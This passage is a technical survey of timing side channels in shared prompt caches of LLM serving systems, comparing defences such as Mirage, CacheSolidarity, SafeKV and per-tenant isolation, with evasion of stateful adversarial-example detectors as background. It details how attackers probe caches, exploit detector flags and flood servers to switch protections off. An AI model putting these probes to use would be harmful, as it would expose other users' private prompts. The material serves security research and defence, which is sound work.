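Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's pictures. A neural network turned each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures had similar lists. The detector flagged a new picture if its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the history was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures.

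The provider would close any account the detector flagged, so Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would need. They suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, to hide which query had triggered the detector. They also tried to evade the detector by rotating, shifting or otherwise changing each picture before sending it, and found that it still worked.

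*Blacklight* (2020) addressed attackers who use many accounts. It computed fingerprints from small segments of each image, compared them with fingerprints of images from all accounts, and rejected close matches instead of closing accounts. The stored fingerprints had to be cleared about once a day. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack. At first, none of the standard attacks succeeded against it.

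The defence failed once attackers began to learn from the rejections. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) sent test queries to find how similar two pictures could be before the defence reacted. They then chose queries that were just different enough to pass but still useful for the attack. This change raised the success rate of the best versions of six known attacks from almost zero against the strongest defence to nearly 100% against all four defences tested. Several attempts to repair the defences did not help much.

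*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analysed the trade-off between catching attacks and not flagging honest users, and *AdvQDet* (2024) proposed a new way to recognise similar pictures. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight never detected an attack with added randomness, though it caught the competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports another attack that evaded Blacklight and warns that detectors of this kind may flag harmless series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera.

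One clear advantage of a cache detector over these systems is that it does not need a rule for what counts as similar. An attacker can still learn something about a picture from an altered copy, but an altered prompt no longer matches the cached text, so the attacker has to send the known opening exactly.

However, a membership test takes only one query, whereas an attack on a classifier usually takes many. Chen and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their defence, which cannot detect an attack that is prepared offline on a different model and sent only when finished.

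The attacker can also learn from Mirage's reactions, much as Feng and colleagues did. A signed-in user's score depends on that user's requests, so an attacker who knows the settings can calculate most of their own score. To check, they can resend one of their own recent prompts, which should be in the cache and does not count towards the score. A slow reply suggests that padding is on and that they should wait longer.

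### When the reaction gives the secret away

CacheSolidarity flags the last block that a request reuses from somebody else's text, so another customer can use the flag's position to learn what the request contained.

An attacker could exploit this under the flagging rule by using one account to cache the candidate text followed by a long random ending. If the victim then sends the candidate with a different ending, CacheSolidarity flags the last block of the candidate. When the attacker resends the whole text from another account, the engine stops reusing the cache at the flag and has to process the long ending. If the victim never sent the candidate, there is no flag and the engine reuses everything. The attacker can therefore infer from a slow reply that the victim sent the candidate. The attacker has to prepare this before the victim's request, so the attack suits text that the attacker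 expects the victim to send soon.

Sun and Xiao read the flags in three ways. Timing the probe directly gave an advantage of 0.973, and timing other requests queued behind it gave 0.980. Adding text so that a flag forced the engine to recompute 2,048 tokens gave 0.981. With CacheSolidarity switched off, the same methods gave at most 0.1, so the defence itself created this leak.

These figures come from the corrected code. In the public version, a bug left behind flags that interrupted cache hits at random. This made the cache work badly and hid part of the leak. The advantage fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 for probes of several blocks but stayed at 0.977 for single blocks.

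Mirage's shared list of known continuations may create a similar problem. Suppose an attacker sends a throwaway question, which brings their score to 1, and then sends an exact copy of a prompt that the victim may have used. If the prompt is on the list, it adds nothing to the score and Mirage doesn't pad the reply. If it is new, the score rises to nearly 2 and Mirage pads the reply.

Padding would then reveal whether somebody had sent that exact prompt. The signal could outlast the cached text, because Mirage keeps the list separately and a padded reply usually takes longer than an ordinary miss. This follows from the published rules, but nobody has reported testing it. Keeping a separate list for each user would remove the signal, but an honest user who repeated a colleague's question would add to their own score.

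### Making honest users pay

An attacker who cannot read the cache can still use the defence against other customers. Mirage's anonymous users share a score, so one of them can trigger padding for all the others whose prompts start the same way.

Mirage's cap on the score limits how long padding lasts after a flood of requests, but it does not stop a slow, steady attacker. One new continuation about every two minutes, or fewer than 30 requests an hour, keeps the score above the threshold indefinitely. Yan and Zhang accept that this can happen and point out that it only delays replies. Users would wait about as long as they would with separate caches, and nobody's text would leak. Signed-in users have their own scores and would notice nothing, unless they reach the provider through a relay that puts all its customers behind one account.

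CacheSolidarity appears easier to disrupt. Suppose many customers share instructions of 1,600 tokens. An attacker could send the first 16 tokens followed by something else, which would flag the first block under the flagging rule. After that, customers who had not already cached their own copy could reuse only 16 tokens of the shared one. Each would need to process the remaining 1,584 tokens once, and the server would need to store a separate copy for each customer.

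Heavy traffic can also switch off CacheSolidarity's protection. Its Activator relaxes the rules when the server seems too busy for anyone to tell hits from misses, and Pennas and colleagues recognise that an attacker might send a burst of requests to make it seem that busy. They base the decision on all recent traffic rather than one user's requests, so a brief spike has less effect, and they keep recording flags while the protection is off. They also rejected a self-adjusting threshold because an attacker could gradually shift it until the protection stayed off.

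These measures make manipulation harder, but the Activator uses only the request rate and the average prompt length. An attacker who sent many short prompts would raise the rate and lower the average length, and both changes make hits and misses appear harder to distinguish. For a long probe sent at the same time, a hit could still be distinguishable from a miss.

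## How do the costs compare with giving each tenant a separate cache?

If each tenant has a separate cache, a probe can hit only text that its own account has sent. Listeners therefore learn nothing about what others have cached, and no detector is needed. But if 64 tenants use the same opening, the GPU has to process it 64 times instead of once.

The server also has to store 64 copies. Llama 3 8B needs about 128 KiB of cache per token at 16-bit precision, so an opening of 2,000 tokens takes about 250 MiB, and 64 copies take nearly 16 GiB. The copies push other text out of the cache, which causes more misses.

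### What isolation makes the GPU repeat

Yan and Zhang compare the highest request rate a server can sustain with a shared cache to the highest it can sustain with separate caches:

capacity ratio = 1 + *h* × *p* / *w*

Here *h* is the share of requests that would have reused another tenant's text, *p* is the average GPU time needed to prefill that text, and *w* is the average GPU time per request with a shared cache, including decoding. Mirage adds no GPU work, so by this formula it keeps the full capacity of a shared cache.

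The table shows how the ratio changes in an invented example.

| Case | *h* | *p* | *w* | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 75 ms | 100 ms | 1.6 |
| The shared opening is twice as long | 0.8 | 150 ms | 100 ms | 2.2 |
| Replies are longer, so decoding takes more time | 0.8 | 75 ms | 300 ms | 1.2 |
| Each tenant sends 20 requests before its copy expires | 0.05 | 75 ms | 100 ms | 1.04 |

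In the last case, the engine processes a tenant's opening once and reuses that tenant's copy 19 times. Isolation therefore adds little work when tenants are busy or the cache keeps text for a long time. It adds the most when many tenants each send one or two requests with the same long opening. The formula leaves out memory, so it underestimates the extra work if the additional copies force the engine to evict useful text.

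The effect on waiting times depends on how busy the server is. At the starting point, a request takes 100 ms of GPU time with a shared cache and 160 ms with separate ones. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and the server handles one at a time, the average time to finish a request is its GPU time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle.

| Requests per second | Shared cache | Separate caches |
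|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 ms | 235 ms |
| 5 | 200 ms | 800 ms |
| 6 | 250 ms | 4,000 ms |
| 7 | 333 ms | The queue keeps growing |

Real engines batch requests, so their times would differ, but the pattern is the same. An extra 60 ms of work has a modest effect on a quiet server but can overload a busy one.

### How much text do tenants share?

Chu and colleagues measured how much of the KV cache requests could reuse in three public datasets.

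| Dataset | Reuse within one user | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompts for many tasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Giving each user a separate cache preserves only the reuse in the middle column, not the last. Most of the reuse survives in multi-turn chat, because each turn resends the user's own conversation, but none survives in the dataset of task prompts.

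These figures probably overstate what a large provider loses, because such providers isolate organisations, not individual users. If a company's application sends the same instructions for a million users, all of those requests can still share one cached copy. The provider loses only the reuse of text that different companies send, such as the public prompt openings of popular coding agents.

The slowdown also depends on the model. In early tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches raised the TTFT by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on Llama 2 70B.

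### What Yan and Zhang measured

Yan and Zhang compared throughput on Llama 3 8B with up to 16 requests in progress. With a separate cache for each tenant, the server levelled off at about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests arrived per second, Mirage completed about 1.6 times as many as the server with separate caches and matched the throughput of a server with no defence. Only 5% of this traffic was sensitive enough to pad.

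By the formula, a ratio of 1.6 means that *h* × *p* / *w* is 0.6, so isolation added 60% to the GPU's work. Yan and Zhang say the result matches their formula, but they calculated the 0.6 from the measured throughput and do not report *h*, *p* and *w* separately. The experiment therefore illustrates the formula but does not test it.

They also had 64 honest tenants share one sensitive opening and measured the TTFT at two loads.

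| Design | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate cache for each tenant | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV-style isolation of sensitive text | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

At the lower load, isolation added 2 ms to the tenants' wait. At the higher load, it more than tripled their wait, while Mirage added 13%. Mirage padded these legitimate requests because the researchers gave all the tenants one shared risk score. It still replied much faster than the isolated servers because it bases its release times on recent misses on its own server, where the GPU was not reprocessing the prompt's opening for every tenant.

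The direction of the gap at 16 requests per second is more informative than its size. If the isolated server's limit was again near 14 requests per second, its queue would have grown throughout the test, and a longer test would have produced a longer wait. A provider would normally add GPUs before reaching that point, so the extra hardware is a better measure of the cost than the delay on an overloaded server. At a capacity ratio of 1.6, an isolated service needs 160 GPUs to handle the load that a service with a shared cache handles with 100.

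In the public-traffic test, 500 simulated users sent prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Mirage's median TTFT was 55.2 ms, compared with 54.4 ms without a defence. On a 14-billion-parameter model, two designs that isolated all traffic raised the median by 44% to 46%. The SafeKV-style design, which left public text shared, added almost nothing to the median.

One of the two isolating designs gave each tenant a separate cache, and the other added a salt to each request. The two were about equally slow. If every request had its own salt, the second design kept tenants from reusing even their own text, so the similar speeds suggest that the simulated users had little of it to reuse. Separate caches would perform better with long conversations and busy applications, where tenants reuse more of their own text.

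The workloads also don't cover a separate cache for each organisation, or a mixed design that shares a fixed public opening and isolates everything after it. Larger models, longer openings or several GPUs per model could change the result in either direction.

### Figures from SafeKV and CacheSolidarity

SafeKV and CacheSolidarity isolate only some of the text, and their designers also report large gains over full isolation.

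| System | Reported gain over separate caches | Engine and GPUs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | 1.6 times the throughput | SGLang, one A40 | 8 billion parameters |
| SafeKV | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput | SGLang, eight H20s | Up to DeepSeek-R1 |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency | vLLM, A100 or H100s | 0.5 to 70 billion parameters |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems because each study measured performance differently. Yan and Zhang counted completed requests as the load rose, while Chu and colleagues divided the total number of tokens by the running time at a fixed 16 requests per second. Pennas and colleagues measured cache hits and TTFT with ten users who each sent 100 requests.

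The gains also depend on how much text users share with one another. Pennas and colleagues built five workloads from ShareGPT prompts. Isolation performed about as well as every other design when users repeated only their own text. It had no cache hits when users shared text only with one another, while CacheSolidarity stayed close to ordinary prefix caching. CacheSolidarity's average TTFT over the five workloads was within 6% of ordinary caching across the models tested.

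Chu and colleagues found the same dependence. With short single requests, all the designs had similar TTFTs. In multi-turn chat on DeepSeek-R1, full isolation added 118% to the TTFT and SafeKV added 34%. On a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, isolation added 50% and SafeKV 12%.

The research teams also tested different versions of SafeKV. Yan and Zhang used a stand-in that sorted prompts into sensitive and public, and it was as fast as Mirage on public traffic. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV on vLLM from its published description and found it consistently slower than CacheSolidarity. In their version, the small model that checks for private information took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with less than 125 ms in Chu and colleagues' own tests. A slower check delays sharing, which causes more cache misses.

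Much of the difference came from hardware. In most of Pennas and colleagues' tests, the checking model shared a GPU with the main model, which slowed both and left less room for the cache. SafeKV came much closer to CacheSolidarity when the checking model had its own GPU, but a throughput figure for the main model doesn't include the cost of that extra GPU.

Neither system protects every prompt, and Pennas and colleagues conclude that a service needing absolute security should use full isolation.

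### Who gets the benefit of the saved work?

On a lightly loaded server, customers may not notice whether a provider pads their requests or isolates their caches. In one of Yan and Zhang's tests, a padded cache hit took 87 ms and recomputing a prompt took 88 ms. In this case, only the provider benefits from padding, because it saves the GPU time that recomputing would use.

Masking gives customers faster replies than separate caches in two situations. If the provider pads only suspicious requests, everyone else receives ordinary fast hits. If the server is near capacity, even padded customers wait less because the queue is shorter. Both benefits also leak information. An attacker can use an unpadded hit in a membership test, and Sun and Xiao's listeners detect the shorter queue.

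Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, meaning a group whose members are allowed to learn what the others have sent. The provider often cannot identify these groups because it sees only accounts, so Sun and Xiao want it to accept an isolation key from whoever can, such as a relay that knows its customers or an employer that knows its teams. Smaller groups give more privacy but make the provider repeat more work.

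This approach can keep much of the useful sharing. Yan and Zhang give the example of two doctors who consult the same patient record. If the hospital is willing to let each doctor learn that the other has used the record, both can use the same salt and reuse one cached copy, which people outside the hospital can't hit.

A provider can also share only public text and isolate the rest. NVIDIA suggests putting a random session identifier right after the system prompt. All sessions can then reuse the system prompt, but nothing after the identifier matches between them. NVIDIA also recommends separate caches for regulated or sensitive work, even though this reduces performance. In Chu and colleagues' test with a common system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, sharing only that prompt was slightly faster than SafeKV.

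Masking is most attractive when openings are long, many trust domains use them, each sends few requests, and the service is near capacity. Under these conditions, *h* and *p* in the formula are large compared with *w*. If hundreds of firms each asked one or two questions about the same 50,000-token report, a GPU using separate caches would have to process the report again for almost every firm, and most copies would expire before anyone reused them.

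Even here, if use of the report doesn't need to be secret, the provider can do better by sharing the cached report and isolating the questions that follow. This keeps nearly all the saved work without any padding. If use of the report must be secret, isolation protects it, while listeners can probably still detect a masked hit. Masking therefore makes sense only for providers that cannot tell where the public text ends, cannot afford the extra GPUs, and mainly want to stop attackers from reconstructing prompts. These providers have to accept that a determined customer may still learn whether a particular text is cached.

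### What providers do now

Commercial providers have chosen isolation, but they draw the boundary in different places.

| Service | Who can share cached text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic | One workspace |
| Microsoft Azure | One subscription |
| Claude models on Google Cloud | One project |
| Fireworks | One account |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless the operator uses salts |

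OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud publish their cache-sharing boundaries themselves. Anthropic used to share caches across an organisation but now shares them only within a workspace, according to Pennas and colleagues. Anthropic keeps the cached tensors and their fingerprints in memory until the entry expires, then promptly deletes them.

Sun and Xiao report that Fireworks and vLLM cite timing attacks as the reason for their isolation features. vLLM added its salt after a 2025 security advisory, CVE-2025-46570, warned that shared prefix caches could leak information through timing. Pennas and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation also warns customers that timing may reveal cache use.

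None of these providers is known to say it masks the timing of cache hits. Pennas and colleagues' survey of commercial services lists only isolation boundaries and retention periods. The providers also advertise the faster replies that masking would hide. OpenAI lists them among the three main benefits of prompt caching, and Anthropic and Google Cloud also promise lower latency. A provider could still delay some replies without announcing it, but customers inside a sharing boundary should assume they can time one another's cache hits.

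## Can any defence keep the speed benefit and leak nothing?

Sun and Xiao prove that, for customers held to ordinary rate limits, no defence can both keep the speed benefit and leak nothing. If another tenant's text improves anything a customer can observe, such as the time to first token or the bill, an attacker who sends the same requests sees the improvement too. A defence that leaks nothing can still save the provider work, but it cannot pass any of that saving on to customers who hit the cache.

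A defence that leaks a little can pass on a little. The proof gives the limit:

average gain ≤ *R* × *k* × ε

Here ε is the largest advantage the defence leaves an attacker in a membership test, *k* is the number of other accounts that have sent the text, and *R* is the range of whatever the customer wants to improve. Suppose the TTFT always lies between 100 and 400 ms, so *R* is 300 ms. If three other accounts have sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can shorten the customer's average wait by at most 300 × 3 × 0.01, or 9 ms. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 90 ms.

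*R* has to cover the full range of possible waits, not only the part that a cache hit changes. If a busy server can keep customers waiting for up to ten seconds, an ε of 0.01 theoretically allows a gain of 300 ms, which is as much as a long hit saves. The limit is therefore strict only when the leakage is very small or the waits vary little. At zero leakage, the gain is zero whatever the range.

### Replacing one account's text at a time

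The proof treats an honest customer as the attacker. Suppose accounts 1, 2 and 3 have all sent a text, and a customer is about to send it too. The proof replaces account 1's copy with random text of the same length that nobody else uses. The customer stays within the rate limits, so an attacker could have sent the same requests. The defence guarantees that no such attacker can detect the replacement with an advantage above ε, so the distribution of everything the customer observes can change by at most ε in total variation distance.

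Replacing account 2's copy changes the customer's view by at most another ε, and so does replacing account 3's. After that, nobody else has sent the text, so the customer gains nothing from sharing. The total change is at most 3ε, or 0.03 in the example. At worst, 3% of outcomes differ by the full 300 ms, which again averages 9 ms over all outcomes.

The result requires ε to hold for every possible pattern of traffic, including an idle server, and for any group of accounts whose combined requests, input tokens and simultaneous requests stay within a chosen budget. The proof does not cover customers with a larger budget, and Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give such customers a benefit while hiding it from everyone else.

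The other accounts must also not reveal the text through their own behaviour. Their replies have fixed lengths, and their later requests may depend on when replies arrive but not on what the replies contain. Otherwise, an account could give away its text even with a separate cache. Sun and Xiao also exclude mixture-of-experts models, where the time a step takes can depend on the content of the prompts.

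The proof holds however the provider identifies its customers. Better account checks or detectors may make ε smaller but cannot increase the gain allowed for a given ε.

### Sharing a text only after many people have sent it

Because the limit rises with *k*, it allows a larger benefit for text that many accounts have sent. With an ε of 0.01 and 100 accounts, the limit no longer restricts the gain. Researchers in cloud storage and computer networking had already tried to share popular data on similar terms.

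*Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) examines deduplication, in which a storage service keeps one copy of a file however many customers upload it. To save bandwidth, the customer's software first sends a fingerprint of the file and skips the upload if the service already has a copy. *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2017) repeats an example from that paper. Alice knows everything in Bob's payroll record except his salary, which is a multiple of 1,000 between 5,000 and 15,000. She backs up all 11 possible versions and watches for the one her software does not upload.

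Harnik and colleagues proposed a secret random threshold for each file, drawn uniformly from 2 to *d*. The service asks for full uploads until the number of copies reaches the threshold. As Zuo and colleagues explain, Alice's first upload of the right version reveals Bob's copy only if the threshold is 2, which has a probability of 1/(*d* − 1). If *d* is 20, the probability is about 5%, but customers upload each popular file in full ten times on average before the service starts saving bandwidth.

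Adding a fixed amount of extra traffic would not work. If the software always uploads at least one chunk of a file, even when the service has them all, Zuo and colleagues point out that Alice can add a chunk of random data to every version. The software then uploads one chunk for the right version and two for each wrong one. If the fixed minimum is raised, Alice can add more random chunks. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues later formally defined security for such schemes in *Side channels in deduplication* (2017) and proved that some trade-off with efficiency is unavoidable.

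*Cache Privacy in Named-Data Networking*, by Acs, Conti and colleagues, studies the same problem in a proposed internet design where routers keep copies of the content they deliver. An attacker can request an item and tell from the delay whether someone else using the same router has fetched it recently. On a local network, one request gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

The researchers first considered treating the first *k* requests for each item as misses. An attacker defeats this by requesting the item until it arrives quickly. If the router waits for ten requests and the attacker needs only seven, other people made three. Their scheme, Random-Cache, therefore draws a separate secret threshold for each item. In the simplest version, if *x* people have already requested an item, the next request gets a visible hit with probability *x*/*K*, where *K* is the number of possible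 thresholds.

Repeating the request averages out random delays but not a random threshold, because the router draws the threshold only once and the attacker's own requests count towards it. The attacker's advantage in detecting one earlier request is 1/*K*, however many requests they send.

With *K* set to 100, the advantage is 0.01. If three people have requested the item and a hit saves 300 ms, the next person saves an average of 9 ms (3% of 300 ms). This equals the maximum in the earlier example, so against an attacker who sees only their own replies, no scheme could save that person more time for the same leakage. But the scheme is slow to become useful, because with 100 possible thresholds, the router treats about the first 50 requests for an item as misses on average.

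Acs and colleagues also observed that perfect privacy is impossible if a router has any chance of showing a hit. Sun and Xiao's later result for zero leakage is similar, but their proof covers everything a customer can observe, not only the answer to each request. It also limits the benefit possible when some leakage is allowed.

### Why random thresholds are weaker in a prompt cache

Random thresholds work less well when people request related items together. Suppose a victim has used 100 related documents once each, and every document has its own threshold, with a 1% chance of revealing that it was cached. An attacker who probes all of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one hit, which is probably enough to infer that the victim used the whole set. Acs and colleagues suggest giving related items one shared counter and threshold, but acknowledge that a router cannot recognise every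 relationship. A prompt cache would face the same problem with successive turns of a conversation or files in a software project.

Sun and Xiao describe another attack. The attacker sends the candidate text from as many accounts as the highest possible threshold, which forces the service to share it. If the victim then sends the text, the request hits the cache, and the attacker's listeners can detect the time it saves. The attacker must know when the victim is likely to send something. The attack also takes up to 100 accounts if the highest threshold is 100, though one account is enough if the service counts requests instead of accounts.

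A prompt cache also has to recompute the text until the threshold is reached. A router can use its cached copy and delay the reply to hide that it did. If a serving engine did the same, the GPU time it saved would speed up the requests queued behind, which could reveal the cache hit. Neither the provider nor its customers therefore benefit from the cache before the threshold.

### Keeping the saving inside the system

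The other option is to use every cached copy but give customers none of the speed. Acs and colleagues suggested that a router could remember how long it took to fetch an item the first time and wait that long before each later reply. The network still carries less traffic. This is perfectly private by their definition, but the definition covers only the reply to each request, not whether someone could notice the lighter traffic elsewhere.

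Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, applies the same idea to prompt caches. But a defence must also control the engine's schedule to hide the saving completely, and Mirage does not.

### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes placing a component between a system and its users to control when each output is released. The component predicts a schedule from public information. It holds outputs that are ready early until their scheduled time. If an output is late, this counts as a misprediction, and the component switches to a slower schedule. For example, it might release a reply every 200 ms at first and every 400 ms after a misprediction.

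An observer can then learn only when the mispredictions happened. If a service sends 1,000 replies with at most one misprediction, there are 1,001 possible patterns, which can carry about ten bits. That limit is useful for protecting a 128-bit encryption key, because at least 118 bits stay unknown. But a membership test needs only one bit. If a cache miss always caused a misprediction and a hit never did, an attacker could get the whole answer while the total leak stayed far below the limit.

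For a single probe, Sun and Xiao instead use this limit:

advantage ≤ chance of a misprediction after a hit + chance of a misprediction after a miss

If the schedule holds for both a cache hit and a miss, the attacker sees the same times. If it fails 1% of the time in one case and 3% in the other, the attacker's advantage is at most the sum, 0.04. That sum also limits how often a reply can leave earlier on a hit than it would have been ready on a miss, so reducing the leakage also reduces the speed benefit.

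Sun and Xiao replayed this defence on their recorded timings under favourable assumptions. The predictor was given the attacker's arrangement of the probe and listeners in advance, and the schedule's penalty doubled after each misprediction. The table gives the results on an idle server at the most cautious setting.

| Cached text and listeners | Upper limit on advantage | Extra average wait compared with separate caches |
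|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.074 | 10 to 12 ms |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.028 | 10 to 12 ms |
| 16 tokens, listeners sized to fill steps | 0.17 | 167 ms |
| 256 tokens, listeners sized to fill steps | 0.32 | 298 ms |

Under load, the limit fell to 0.1 in only two of eight combinations of load and attack, and in those two, replies came 554 and 564 ms later than with separate caches. The limit is an upper bound, so a real attack might be less successful. But the delays are averages for the hit world, so even when the shared cache had skipped work, customers waited longer than if the engine had processed the text again. A real predictor would also have to work without knowing the attacker's arrangement.

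### Releasing every step at a deadline

A serving engine works in steps, so a provider could release each step's tokens at a fixed time after the step starts. The provider would set that time by measuring how long steps of each size take and adding a margin. If a full step normally takes 156 ms and the margin is 2%, the provider releases its tokens after about 159 ms, even if the GPU finished early because some of the text was in the cache.

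Sun and Xiao tested this in a microbenchmark that ran the matrix multiplications of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. With no margin, an observer could detect the skipped work with an advantage of 0.98. With a 2% margin, the advantage was 0.55. The GPU runs faster after a hit leaves it idle, so the next steps miss fewer deadlines. With a 5% margin, the signal disappeared, and each step took 2.3% longer than when run back to back.

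When the researchers repeated the test, every step met its deadline, but the signal returned. Margins of 3%, 5% and 7% left an advantage of between 0.19 and 0.57, while 4% left no readable signal. This time the leak came from the timer that released the tokens. It went off slightly late, and the delay varied with GPU idle time by about 10 microseconds on average.

The two runs also measured normal step times differently, so their margins are not comparable. The first run's 5% deadline fell between the repeat's 3% and 4% deadlines. With only 80 to 100 trials per condition, the results don't identify a safe margin. A remote attacker would probably find the timer leak hard to use, because replies from a single step reached clients on another machine about 0.1 ms apart, ten times the size of the signal. But a provider that promises zero leakage cannot depend on network noise to hide the leak.

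### A replica that never shares

Sun and Xiao show that zero leakage is possible in principle. Their design adapts StopWatch, an earlier cloud system that runs several copies of a program and releases each output at the median of the copies' output times. Running real copies of a language model would take far more computation than the cache saves, so the design simulates only the scheduler. This simulated copy, or replica, receives the same requests but treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss.

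The real engine then follows the replica's schedule:

1. The replica chooses the batch for the next step and looks up a fixed duration for it, long enough for any real step of that shape.
2. The engine runs the same batch but skips tokens that it can take from other tenants' cached text.
3. The engine waits until the replica's step ends, then releases the results.

In the earlier queue example, requests A, B and C wait behind a 2,500-token probe, and a full step takes 150 ms. Suppose the replica allows 155 ms for a full step.

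| Step ends after | Replica's batch | What the GPU computes after a hit on 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 155 ms | First 2,000 tokens of the probe | Nothing |
| 310 ms | Last 500 tokens of the probe, all of A | The whole batch |
| 465 ms | All of B | The whole batch |
| 620 ms | All of C | The whole batch |

The replies start at the same times whether the probe hits or misses, so neither the probe nor the listeners reveal anything. The hit saves the GPU 150 ms of work, but C's reply starts after 620 ms, 20 ms later than with separate caches. Tenants still get faster replies when they reuse their own text, because the replica counts those hits as usual.

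The replica must also determine everything else customers can observe. The engine must send refusals, errors, usage records and bills when the replica would, with the same contents. The engine must also keep every block of text that the replica would have kept. The memory saved by sharing must not make tenants' own entries last longer.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. Every real step must finish within its allotted time, and the release timer must be exact, unlike the one in the microbenchmark. A prompt's output must depend only on its own tokens and random seed. On many engines, small rounding differences depend on which other requests share the step and can occasionally change a word. Preventing this takes special GPU code (batch-invariant kernels), which the tested version of vLLM lacked. The proof also covers only one copy of the engine, not a service that spreads requests over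 several. Nobody has reported building the full design.

### Why the padding keeps growing

In the example, the replica makes each full step 5 ms longer than necessary. A hit saves 150 ms of work once, but the extra 5 ms recurs at every step. If the engine stays busy, the padding adds up to 150 ms after 30 steps, or about 4.7 seconds. A request at the back of the queue then starts 150 ms later than it would with separate caches, and the delay grows until the engine runs out of work.

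The provider cannot avoid this by padding only the steps that contain a hit, because the padding would then reveal the hit. It also cannot measure how long the skipped work would have taken, because the GPU never did it. Suppose the provider knows only that a step takes between 150 and 155 ms without a hit. After a hit, it has to wait until 155 ms have passed, in case the skipped work would have taken that long. After a miss, it knows the real duration, but it must still wait until 155 ms have passed so that the miss looks like a hit.

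Sun and Xiao prove that this extra wait is unavoidable for defences that keep the engine's usual schedule, skip cached work, and hide hits only by pausing or holding outputs. The proof applies when prompts fill every step. Each new kind of step that might contain a hit adds padding equal to the provider's uncertainty about that kind of step.

The table shows how soon the padding equals the time one hit saves (68 ms for 1,024 tokens and about 300 ms for 4,096), assuming every step might contain a hit.

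| Uncertainty, as a share of a full step | 1,024-token hit | 4,096-token hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 52 s | 231 s |
| 0.77% | 8.8 s | 39 s |
| 8% | 0.9 s | 3.8 s |
| 16% | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |

The two smaller figures come from a table of step times measured by Sun and Xiao. The table doesn't account for GPUs speeding up after being idle. The two larger figures are the errors of a formula they fitted to predict TTFT. A real service could do better than the table if the same kinds of steps recur and the provider learns their exact durations, as might happen with SGLang's fixed prefill chunks. The engine could also fill the gap with other work of exactly the same shape, but that usually means recomputing the cached text. The proof doesn't cover defences that reorder requests.

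The padding does not grow with the number of hits, so a busy shared cache has less padding per unit of work saved. But the GPU time saved by hits is idle time that the provider cannot use to serve customers sooner, while the padding reduces the number of requests the server can handle. A lockstep service therefore has slightly less capacity than one with separate caches, whereas Mirage has more.

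The provider can use the idle time to save electricity or to run its own work, as long as that work never delays a reply. Saving electricity requires locking the GPU's clock speed, so that idling doesn't make later steps faster. Sun and Xiao suggest the design for providers that care more about energy than capacity. Such a provider could share the saving through lower prices fixed in advance, which would not depend on what anyone had cached.
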